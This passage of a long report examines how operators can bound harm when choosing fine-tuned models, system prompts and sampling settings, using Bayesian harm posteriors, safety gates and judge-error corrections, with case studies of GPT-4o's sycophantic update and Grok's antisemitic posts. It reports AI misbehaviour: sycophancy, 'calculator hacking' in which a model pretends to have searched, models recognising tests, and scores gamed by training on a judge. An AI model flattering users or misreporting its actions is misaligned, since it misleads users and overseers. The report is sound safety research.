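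The proof also requires a much larger error allowance than the experiments can have used. In a smaller test that Chen and colleagues ran on an artificial problem, the true safety margins at the start were between 0.26 and 0.52, but their formula gives an error allowance of more than 50 for each estimated margin. With an allowance that large, the algorithm could never have confirmed that its starting point was safe.

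### Limiting how many examples get worse

Average damage can be low even when a small group of prompts has a serious problem. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the limit on average damage with a limit on how many safety examples may get noticeably worse. For each example, they record how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of a known safe answer. At most 5% of examples may show a drop of more than 0.1. A drop of 0.1 makes the safe answer about 10% less likely.

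Suppose fine-tuning leaves 90 of 100 examples unchanged and causes a drop of 0.5 in each of the other ten. The average drop is 0.05, so a limit of 0.1 on the average would allow this model. The new rule would reject it because 10% of the examples exceed the threshold. The new rule is closer to a limit on realised harm, although it counts damaged examples instead of harmed users.

Training can't follow a simple count, because a tiny change in the model can make the count jump. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore use a smoother condition that is strict enough to guarantee the original one. With their chosen numbers, the smoother condition simplifies to

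average of max(0, drop) ≤ 0.005.

In the experiments, the method limited an average, but a very strict one in which examples that improve can't offset examples that get worse. Cumulative violation works the same way, because cautious rounds can't offset rounds that exceed the limit. At each training step, the method takes the ordinary update if it respects the condition and otherwise makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy it. This roughly doubles the time per step.

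The hardest test used school mathematics problems, with harmful examples making up half of the training data. These are the results for the small Qwen model:

| Version | Harmful answers | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| After safety training | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| After chance-constrained fine-tuning | 36.0% | 26.7% |

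The constraint prevented nearly all of the added harm and most of the gain in accuracy. The remaining gain is uncertain because accuracy varied by about 11 percentage points across three runs.

A limit on deterioration also depends on the quality of the starting model. For the Llama model in the same study, safety training raised the share of harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6%. The method then kept the share between 77.6% and 79.4%, depending on the task. It prevented further deterioration, but no sensible harm limit would permit deploying such a model. During training, the study measures the probability of fixed safe answers, and Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that judging the model's own answers would be a natural improvement.

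These methods use gradients to train a single final model, whereas Thompson sampling draws from posteriors to decide which version the next user gets. The methods could supply good candidates for Thompson sampling, and HC-RLHF's safety test could screen those candidates first. No published study seems to have used Thompson sampling with separate posteriors for benefit and harm to choose among fine-tuned versions in live use.

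### Turning offline tests into a prior

In the steering example, a strict gate barred every strength at the start because there was no evidence about any of them. Offline tests can provide this evidence. Suppose a fine-tuned version gives 40 harmful answers to 2,000 test prompts, a rate of 2%. Updating a uniform prior with these results gives a Beta(41, 1961) posterior, under which the harm rate is almost certainly below a limit of 5%.

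That prior would be far too narrow if real users ask different questions from those in the test. One can correct for this by counting each test answer as a fraction of a live one. If the fraction is 7.5%, the 40 harmful and 1,960 harmless answers count as 3 and 147, and the prior becomes Beta(3, 147). Its mean is still 2%, and the chance that the harm rate exceeds the limit is about 2%, low enough to pass a strict gate.

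The right fraction depends on how far off such tests usually are. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this at OpenAI. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same check to real traffic.

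The estimates differed from the live rates by a factor of 1.75 on average, or 2.44 when public conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced OpenAI's recent ones. By a rough calculation, an average error of 1.75 justifies giving the prior about as much weight as three observed harmful answers, and an error of 2.44 justifies fewer than two. Using more test prompts doesn't change these limits, because it reduces random error but doesn't make the prompts more like real use.

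The discount determines how quickly a harm posterior can recover from a misleading test. Suppose the test found a harm rate of 2% but the live rate is 6%, and a gate at 0.5 bars a version once its harm rate is more likely than not to exceed the 5% limit.

| Prior | Live exposures before the gate bars the version | Harmful answers by then |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers count in full | About 5,900 | About 360 |
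| Test answers count at 7.5% | About 480 | About 29 |

Discounting makes the prior less certain, but it doesn't correct a wrong average. OpenAI also tests its models on Challenging Prompts, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On these, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time, about 60 times its live rate of 0.11%. An operator has to rescale such results before using them, for instance by comparing earlier models' test results with their live rates. Rescaling fails if the test never detects the problem. The extremism prompts produced no unsafe answers from any of the models, although the live rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

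Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues used a detector to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the material from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

A new version's prior could instead start from the previous version's live harm rate. Overall, the simulations predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming that they hadn't changed since GPT-5.2. But the simulations had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Old rates are most misleading in such categories, so simulations and old rates complement each other.

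The largest prediction error was far outside the usual range. It involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but real traffic had 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. An operator can allow for such errors by putting perhaps a tenth of the prior's weight on a much wider range of harm rates.

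HC-RLHF's guarantee is exposed to the same problem, since Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts after release resemble those in the safety test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was one of the models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week in the spring of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

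The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy. The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

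Before the release, offline tests looked fine, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't test for sycophancy. The company weighed the good test results against the testers' impressions and decided to launch.

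Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a later summary of New York Times reporting, is less favourable to the company. It reports that a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but that others at OpenAI overruled the team after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

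### What a harm posterior would have needed

A harm posterior can include sycophantic answers only if a judge labels them. OpenAI later built such a measure, described in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and used it to score answers to realistic conversations. The average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, so the offline measure predicted the size of the live improvement fairly well. But OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. Such training can improve a model's scores from a particular judge more than it improves the answers, so a harm posterior should use a judge that played no part in the training.

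With a judge in place, the A/B test would probably have been large enough. Suppose the harm limit is 8%, the harm prior is Beta(1, 19), and the new version's true rate of sycophantic answers is 12%. If 24 of 200 labelled answers are sycophantic, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds the limit is about 95%. An operator could label 200 answers by hand in a few days.

The judge must also be independent of users' approval. If thumbs-up ratings define benefit, a flattering model gets a better benefit posterior, and Thompson sampling assigns it more users. Without a harm posterior, the algorithm would have assigned even more users to the sycophantic version as ratings accumulated. If the harm posterior had used thumbs-down ratings, the sycophantic version could have appeared safer.

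The combined update needed its own harm posterior because the changes looked good separately but performed badly together. Test results for the individual changes are weak evidence about the combination, just as results for two drugs given separately are weak evidence about giving both. An operator could use these results in the prior, but only with much less weight.

A single flattering answer may do little damage, but weeks of validation could reinforce someone's anger or a bad decision. A judge that sees one answer at a time would miss much of this harm. Each exposure would have to be a whole conversation, or a user's conversations over several weeks, so the harm data would arrive late. The operator could use partial results by weighting them for incomplete follow-up, as the Joint TITE-CRM does, but the rollout took only two days.

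An offline prior might have underestimated the risk even with a suitable test. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues' simulation predicted emotional reliance on the model, which is closely related to sycophancy, in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate in deployment was 32.1. A prior based on the previous model's rate of 12.6 would have been almost as inaccurate.

The testers' unease could have justified a more cautious prior. If experts sense a problem they can't name, an operator can give good offline results less weight and label more live answers before expanding the release. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking releases based on such impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

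The hardest part would have been knowing to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had at least discussed that risk beforehand, but other harms may be unexpected. Williams and colleagues use an automated audit to search simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. It would have found calculator hacking before users encountered it in GPT-5.1. However, they could test the audit on only this one new misbehaviour, which was relatively common. Finding rarer problems requires very large samples. OpenAI calculates on its alignment blog that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

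## Choosing system prompts and sampling settings

A system prompt is the easiest part of a deployed model to change. The operator edits a few sentences and every new conversation uses them, with no training run. But prompts are the worst fit for methods borrowed from dose-finding, because they have no natural order. An operator can't rank prompts from low to high as a trial ranks doses, and so can't escalate one step at a time or fit a dose curve. Harm can also differ greatly between two prompts that look alike.

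### The Grok update of July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code behind Grok, its chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. The company later said the update had unexpectedly added old instructions that were no longer meant to be used, according to a statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*.

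xAI experimented with the prompt to find the cause and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* reports that Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later. Grok's public account went offline on Tuesday evening, but people could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts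 antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI apologised, removed the old code and restructured the system. eWeek reports that Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation into alleged insults to the president, and that a court restricted access to Grok's content.

None of the three lines is an instruction to be hateful, and the last two would look ordinary in most prompts. The line about tone also makes harm depend on what users write. A chatbot that mirrors a hateful post will produce a hateful reply, and tests on polite posts would probably have missed this.

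In this episode, a code update changed the prompt, so an operator who tracked only the intended prompt would have added the new results to the old harm record. Suppose that record holds 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the harm limit is 1%, and the altered prompt produces harmful answers 10% of the time. The combined rate would reach the limit only after another 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful. With a new posterior that starts from Beta(1, 99), the chance that the harm rate exceeds the limit would be 88% after 2 harmful answers in 20. Operators should therefore log the full text that the model receives and start a new posterior whenever it changes.

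Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured a jump of this kind in Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The existing prompt produced sycophantic messages 2.72% of the time. A new version, called "Conversational brevity", produced them 13.78% of the time, although nothing about brevity suggests flattery. Two other new versions stayed at 2.16% and 2.41%. But "Conversational brevity" had the lowest rate of safety violations, such as unsolicited diagnoses, at 0.010%, so a judge that checked only for those would have ranked it best.

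### How many exposures a list of prompts needs

With independent posteriors, each prompt needs enough data of its own to pass the safety gate. Suppose the harm limit is 5%, the harm prior is Beta(1, 19) and the strict gate threshold is 0.1. A prompt with 1 harmful answer in 50 has a 13% chance of exceeding the limit, so the gate bars it. With 2 in 100, the chance falls to 6% and the prompt passes.

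If each prompt needs 100 labelled answers, 5 prompts need 500 and 20 prompts need 2,000. The total grows much faster when an operator combines instructions. Ten optional sentences, each included or left out, make 1,024 possible prompts, which would need about 102,000 answers.

Longer lists of prompts also produce more errors. A prompt with a true harm rate of 2% has only about a 68% chance of passing after 100 answers. A prompt with a true rate of 8% has about a 1% chance, so if all 1,024 prompts were that harmful, about a dozen would pass by luck.

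A permissive gate avoids most of this testing but lets more harmful answers reach users. In the steering example, users received 14 harmful answers before the 0.9 gate barred a setting, so ten equally harmful prompts could produce up to 140. Thompson sampling would drop some of these prompts sooner because they help too little, but it would keep using the most helpful ones. It also does not always save data. *Adaptive Experiments Under Data Sparse Settings* (2025) reports that adaptive designs in education have sometimes needed more data than equal assignment to reach similar certainty.

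### Sharing evidence between prompts

Describing each prompt by its features and estimating their effects can reduce the number of exposures. Ten optional sentences give 1,024 possible prompts, but a simple model has only eleven unknowns (a starting rate and one effect per sentence) instead of a separate rate for each prompt. Every answer then provides evidence about many prompts.

If sentences interact, the model may underestimate their combined harm. Suppose the basic prompt harms 2% of users and two sentences each add one percentage point on their own. The model predicts 4% for both together, within a 5% limit. If the true rate is 12%, the gate will admit a harmful prompt based on evidence from other prompts. The GPT-4o update failed in a similar way.

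If the prompts have no common set of sentences, their features can come from an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes bandit methods that use embeddings and clustering to search large sets of prompts.

*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in theory and in offline tests. An earlier bound on the chance of choosing the wrong prompt has a factor of K³ when the K prompts are independent. The paper's bound for shared linear features has a factor of about log₂ K. For 100 prompts, this reduces the factor from a million to about 7. The practical benefit is smaller than this suggests, because both factors multiply a term that shrinks exponentially with the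 number of evaluations. The new bound also requires at least 3,150 evaluations for 100 prompts with ten features, and the largest experiment used 1,000.

In the experiments, the algorithms searched for the prompt that gave the best summaries while meeting a limit on length. A chosen prompt received its quality score, or zero if it missed the limit by more than 10%. For 100 prompts on one Gemma model, with an average of three evaluations per prompt, testing all prompts equally gave a score of 0.021. Dropping poor prompts along the way raised this to 0.134 with independent estimates, and using shared features to pool evidence across prompts raised it only slightly further, to 0.139.

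Zhu and colleagues measured how the correlation between two prompts' accuracy falls as the distance between their embeddings grows. At a distance of 0.1, the correlation was about 0.56 on a financial formula task and 0.86 on a task of labelling financial terms. At a distance of 0.3, it fell to 0.18 and 0.64. A correlation of 0.18 means that one prompt's accuracy explains only about 3% of the variation in the other's. Harm may be even less predictable than accuracy.

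Features can also depend on wording that shouldn't matter. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit to choose which language model answers each request, based on features of the request. Paraphrasing the request changed the choice 16.7% of the time. A rule for near-ties cut this to 2.4%, with a small loss in overall performance.

A hierarchical model shares evidence between prompts without needing a description of each one. It assumes that the prompts' rates come from a common distribution, learns that distribution from earlier prompts, and uses it as the prior for the next one. Zhu and colleagues used such a model to estimate benefit. The 19 new prompts they had tested raised the share of users returning the next day by an average of 1.02%. One prompt showed a gain of 6.53%, which the model reduced to 2.53% because much of such a large gain was probably luck.

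For harm, the same correction can make a dangerous prompt look safe. If earlier prompts all had sycophancy rates near 2.4%, the learned prior might be Beta(12, 488), and a new prompt would pass a strict gate before there was any data on it. If that prompt behaved like "Conversational brevity", its estimated rate would pass 5% only after about 148 exposures, including 20 sycophantic messages. With a prior that had the same average but a tenth of the weight, this would take about 15 exposures, including 2 sycophantic messages.

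*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) uses a simpler version of this idea, in which an untried prompt starts with the average loss of all prompts tried so far. That is a reasonable guess about usefulness, but rare exceptions matter more than the average when estimating harm.

### Temperature and the SafeTune search

Sampling settings control how a language model picks each token from its list of probabilities, and are unrelated to Thompson sampling. The best known is temperature, T, which replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to one. Unlike prompts, temperatures can be ordered from low to high, but harm does not necessarily rise with temperature. Suppose a model's next token has an 80% chance of starting a refusal and a 20% chance of starting a harmful answer. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of refusal to 94%.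 If the chance of refusal starts at 40%, the same change lowers it to 31%. A lower temperature strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, so its effect on harm can depend on the system prompt.

d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, searched for safer combinations offline. They varied temperature, two limits on which tokens the model may pick, maximum answer length, a repetition penalty and three system prompts, such as "You are a safe assistant." An evolutionary algorithm kept the better combinations and mixed them to make new ones, with 20 combinations in each of 15 generations.

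The model was Qwen3.5 0.8B, which had given harmful answers 46.7% of the time when tested on a larger set of harmful requests. The search used only two requests, one about building a fake banking site and one about making bullets, and ran ten times for each. For both requests, SafeTune made answers less harmful and more relevant, with large and statistically significant differences.

Each score came from only five answers. If every combination had the 46.7% harm rate, about 13 of the 300 in a search would produce five harmless answers by chance. The reported results also seem to use the same scores that selected the winners, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Even without this bias, five harmless answers are weak evidence of safety, since under a Beta(1, 19) prior they lower the probability that the harm rate exceeds 5% only from 38% to 29%.

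The most influential parameter was the repetition penalty, and the best combinations all encouraged repetition. d'Aloisio and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful, so a broken answer can pass as harmless. They measure relevance by similarity to the request, which an answer might increase by repeating the user's words. The search may therefore have found some safer answers and some that were merely worse. d'Aloisio and colleagues plan to examine the answers' quality and to test more models and requests.

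### A grid of 48 guardrails

In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested safety instructions and filters around Mistral-7B-Instruct. The system prompt could include any combination of four pieces of text, two warning against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and two against writing malware. With three filter modes, this made 48 settings. Abdulkadir tested each setting on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests, which produced 7,200 answers in total.

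An automated search with Optuna software tried 24 settings on 30 requests each, then retested the best five on all 150 requests. It found settings about as good as the best in the grid. Abdulkadir reports that the search used about a tenth as many evaluations as the grid and took about an eighth of the time. However, the evaluation figure counts only the 720 answers from the first stage. Retesting brings the total to 1,470, about a fifth of the grid's.

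With ten requests of each type, a measured rate of 45% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Even with 50 requests, the standard error is 7 points, which makes most comparisons between settings unreliable. For example, one combination of three safety texts, tested without a filter, raised malware success from 48% to 60%. Chance could easily explain that difference of six more successes in 50 requests.

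The filter modes have misleading names. "Mild" blocks an answer when a classifier puts the probability of harm at 0.5 or more, while "strict" uses a threshold of 0.8 and therefore blocks less.

Abdulkadir acknowledges that the same classifier also serves as the judge. This may be a bigger problem than shared blind spots, because the classifier scores the request along with the answer. If the judge, like the mild filter, counts scores of 0.5 and above as harmful, every answer it still labels harmful under that filter must be the standard refusal that the filter inserted. The published jailbreak success rate of 88–90% under that filter may therefore mostly reflect how alarming the requests were.

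### Choosing prompts with real users

Several teams have published methods for choosing prompts or models from live results, though not all tested them on real users.

| Work | What varies | Source of results | Treatment of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | System prompts | Chatbot users | Limit on which prompt becomes the default |
| Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt* | 20 tutoring prompts | 359 students | Unmeasured |
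| *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) | Versions of a model | Users in A/B tests | Outside the primary measures, which track engagement |
| TensorZero's *Bandits in your LLM Gateway* | Prompts and models | Data-extraction example | Unmeasured in the example |
| Bao and colleagues | Models | Public benchmark | Absent from the combined score |

Chang and colleagues ran their bandit with Dutch high-school students in March and April 2026. Eighty percent of the time, it used the prompt that looked best. Otherwise it drew one at random, favouring those with higher estimated probabilities. Education experts had checked the prompts beforehand, but the live score tracked only teaching and engagement. Data were very scarce, since 389 of the 656 conversations used the standard prompt. The other 267 were spread across 19 prompts and 13 subjects, or about one conversation for each combination of prompt and subject.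 Students went on to practice exercises after 28.1% of the conversations with randomly drawn prompts and 19.6% of those in the control group, but the bandit's overall improvement was not statistically significant.

TensorZero, which makes software for managing requests to language models, offers a bandit algorithm that stops once it has identified the best option on one metric. The company doesn't use Thompson sampling for this because, as in Yang and colleagues' work, the method collects too little evidence on options that perform nearly as well as the best one. An operator could choose harm as the metric, but the algorithm would then not account for benefit. TensorZero plans to support several objectives but does not yet do so.

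Bao and colleagues tested a form of Thompson sampling. Without prior training on complete results, it sent 73% of requests to one model and scored 70.0, no better than always using the best single model, which scored 70.3.

The Ash trials seem to be the only ones here that impose a limit on harm. Clinical experts review one to three new prompts, users try them for about 48 hours, and the team promotes the prompt with the best retention among those that haven't made safety or sycophancy worse. Because this is an A/B test, the limit affects which prompt is promoted, but not which prompts users get during the test. For example, the "conversational brevity" prompt failed the sycophancy check after users had already tried it. Separate monitoring can trigger a rollback if safety deteriorates.

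The check also compares each prompt with the current one instead of with a fixed harm limit, so small increases that it fails to detect could add up over many rounds. That doesn't seem to have happened in the eight rounds so far, in which sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%.

### Why a combined score can buy harm with benefit

A combined score subtracts a penalty for harm from the benefit, for example b − w·h, where w is the weight on harm. Here are three invented prompts.

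| Prompt | Helpful answers | Harmful answers | Score with w = 2 | Score with w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| B | 65% | 4% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| C | 90% | 11% | 0.68 | 0.35 |

With a weight of 2, C wins because its extra helpful answers more than offset its extra harmful ones. A 5% limit excludes C however helpful it is, which leaves B as the best prompt. No weight selects B, because B beats A only if w is below 2.5 and beats C only if w is above about 3.6. A weight high enough to rule out C therefore also rules out B.

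Choosing a weight is difficult in practice too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of three versions of a model, each with a different weight on predicted "love" reactions from users. A weight of 0.1 raised these reactions by 9.7%. The version with the highest weight began ending conversations unnecessarily. Chang and colleagues' tutoring score used weights based on correlations with human ratings, which gave students' curiosity a negative weight. A prompt that made students more curious would therefore lose points unless it improved something else.

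One advantage of a combined score is that it still counts harm below the limit, such as B's extra harm compared with A. An operator could use both, as EffTox does, by applying a limit first and then scoring the prompts that pass.

A combined score also always ranks some setting first, even if every setting is unacceptable. Abdulkadir's search minimised a weighted sum of malware success, jailbreak success, harmful answers to harmless requests, and delay. If the published figures are taken at face value, jailbreak success never fell below 88% in the grid, yet the search still selected a setting. Even a 50% limit on jailbreak success would have ruled out every setting in the grid.

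## How AI deployments differ from drug trials

Matchpoint's team accepted toxicity in up to 40% of patients because blast-phase leukaemia usually kills within a year. No chatbot operator could accept such a high rate of serious harm, such as encouraging a delusion. An operator with millions of users might set the limit at 1 in 10,000 or lower, which changes how much evidence each setting needs and how far the judge can be trusted.

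### What a low limit costs in exposures

Suppose the harm prior is uniform and n exposures under a setting have caused no harm. The harm posterior is then Beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that the harm rate is below θ is

1 − (1 − θ)^(n + 1).

For 95% confidence, n + 1 must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ). With a limit of θ = 30%, this ratio is 3.00/0.357 = 8.4, so eight harmless exposures are enough. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the ratio is about 29,956, so each setting needs about 30,000 harmless exposures. For small limits, the number needed is close to 3/θ.

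| Harm limit | Harmless exposures for 95% confidence | Chance of exceeding the limit before any data | Harmless exposures before a 0.9 gate opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 70% | 0 |
| 5% | 58 | 95% | 2 |
| 1% | 298 | 99% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,955 | 99.99% | 1,053 |

With the lowest limit, a uniform prior bars every untried setting, even under a gate as permissive as Matchpoint's 0.95. The operator therefore needs a more informative prior, such as Beta(1, 9999), which has a mean of 1 in 10,000 and gives a 37% chance of exceeding the limit. A gate at 0.5 would allow an untried setting with this prior, but only because the prior carries as much weight as 10,000 real exposures.

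Good settings will also often fail this test. A setting with half the permitted harm rate has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 exposures without a harmful answer. If one harmful answer occurs, reaching 95% confidence takes about 47,000 exposures in total.

A service with a million interactions a day produces 30,000 exposures in about 43 minutes. Labelling them correctly is much harder.

### Published rates of serious harm

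*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public figures, based on language models' ratings of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About 0.076% of the conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a persecution delusion. That is roughly 1 in 1,300, more than seven times a limit of 1 in 10,000. Users showed signs of having adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and showed signs, such as later regret, of having acted against their own values in 0.018%.

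These rates could be too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. They could also be too high, because the rating model may have wrongly rated some conversations as severe. It was within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is good agreement for most purposes but not for counting events this rare. If it wrongly rated 0.04% of conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.076%.

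OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. These figures measure distress among users. Calculating a rate of harm by ChatGPT would also require knowing how often it answered such users badly. OpenAI reports that an update cut undesired answers in live traffic by 65–80%, but doesn't give the rates before or after. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no complete public data on how often chatbots encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it.

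### Why most flags are false

Suppose the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate). A million answers then contain 100 harmful ones, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless answers, so only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct.

If every flag counts as a harm, the harm posterior will settle at 1.009%, about a hundred times the true rate. Doubling the true harm rate moves the posterior only to 1.018%, while raising the judge's false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% moves it to 1.109%, so it mostly measures the judge's mistakes. If the true harm rate were 30%, as in a cancer trial, about 97% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

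Tests of real judges show the same effect. *HALLMARK* (2026) measured how well language models detect faulty citations in papers. If 2% of citations were faulty, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms.

### Correcting for the judge

Epidemiologists solved the basic problem decades ago for imperfect medical tests. If p is the share of answers that the judge flags, s its sensitivity and f its false alarm rate, then p = s·h + f·(1 − h). Solving for the harm rate gives

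h = (p − f)/(s − f).

In the example, (0.010089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001, which is the true rate. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

In practice, people have to estimate s and f by labelling a calibration set of answers and comparing their labels with the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the result. Rewritten for harm, their variance formula is

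[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + h²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration set. For common outcomes, the correction needs few calibration answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 give a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

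For rare harms, this correction requires an impractical number of calibration answers. With 10,000 harmless calibration answers, uncertainty about f alone gives the corrected harm rate a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, eleven times the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to half the rate would take about five million such answers. People could reach the same precision without the judge by labelling about 40,000 randomly chosen answers.

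Having people check the flagged answers works much better. In the million-answer example, they would check about 10,000 answers, find about 90 harmful ones and divide that count by the judge's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is known, the standard error would be only about a tenth of the harm rate. But the sensitivity is hard to measure, because harmful answers that the judge missed are so rare that finding one would take about 100,000 checks of unflagged answers.

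*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to measure the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. The system samples risky-looking content more often and gives those items less weight to compensate, so an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts one-tenth as much.

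Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, the false alarm rate is 99% of the measured rate. They also treat a sudden rise as suspect until the model has relabelled the sample and experts have checked the most influential items. That makes sense for a dashboard, but during a live experiment an operator should stop using the setting during the checks, because the rise may be real.

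### When each setting changes the judge's errors

The judge's error rates may also vary between settings, which would bias comparisons of those settings. Suppose two system prompts each have a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000, but one produces blunter answers, which raise the judge's false alarm rate from 1% to 1.2%. Correcting both prompts' results for a 1% false alarm rate would make the blunter prompt look 23 times as harmful as it is. If a gentler style lowered the false alarm rate to 0.8%, the same correction would give a negative harm rate.

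Fiedler (2026) studied this error for accuracy in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler recommends checking s − f, a measure of judge quality known as Youden's J, separately for each model. A judge with a J of zero does no better than chance. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 for a Gemma model's. In that subject, using one calibration for both models could produce a confident but wrong estimate of which model was more accurate.

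A method called PPI++ was more stable in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from human labels for the model being evaluated and uses the judge's labels to reduce random error. But every setting needs its own human labels, so testing 20 prompts requires 20 calibration sets.

If the operator knows only a range for the judge's error, they may only be able to estimate a range for the harm rate. For example, with a false alarm rate between 0.9% and 1.1%, the harm rate in the million-answer example could be anywhere from zero to 12 in 10,000. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops an estimator for judges whose errors have known bounds.

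The human labels aren't perfect either. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to assess answers to people in distress, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

### Delayed harm and changing users

Doctors in the Matchpoint trial knew that follow-up ended after eight weeks, but a chatbot operator usually can't see what users do after a conversation ends. Insecure code written by a coding agent may do no damage until someone attacks it months later. Time-to-event methods can give partial weight to incomplete follow-up, but only if someone eventually observes the outcome.

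Some harm also builds up within a conversation. In most of the clusters of belief distortion that Sharma and colleagues examined, the distortion escalated as the conversation went on. Persecution stories often grew over 30 to 50 exchanges or more.

Users also change. Among conversations on which users gave feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether it rose because of changes in the models, the users or who chose to give feedback.

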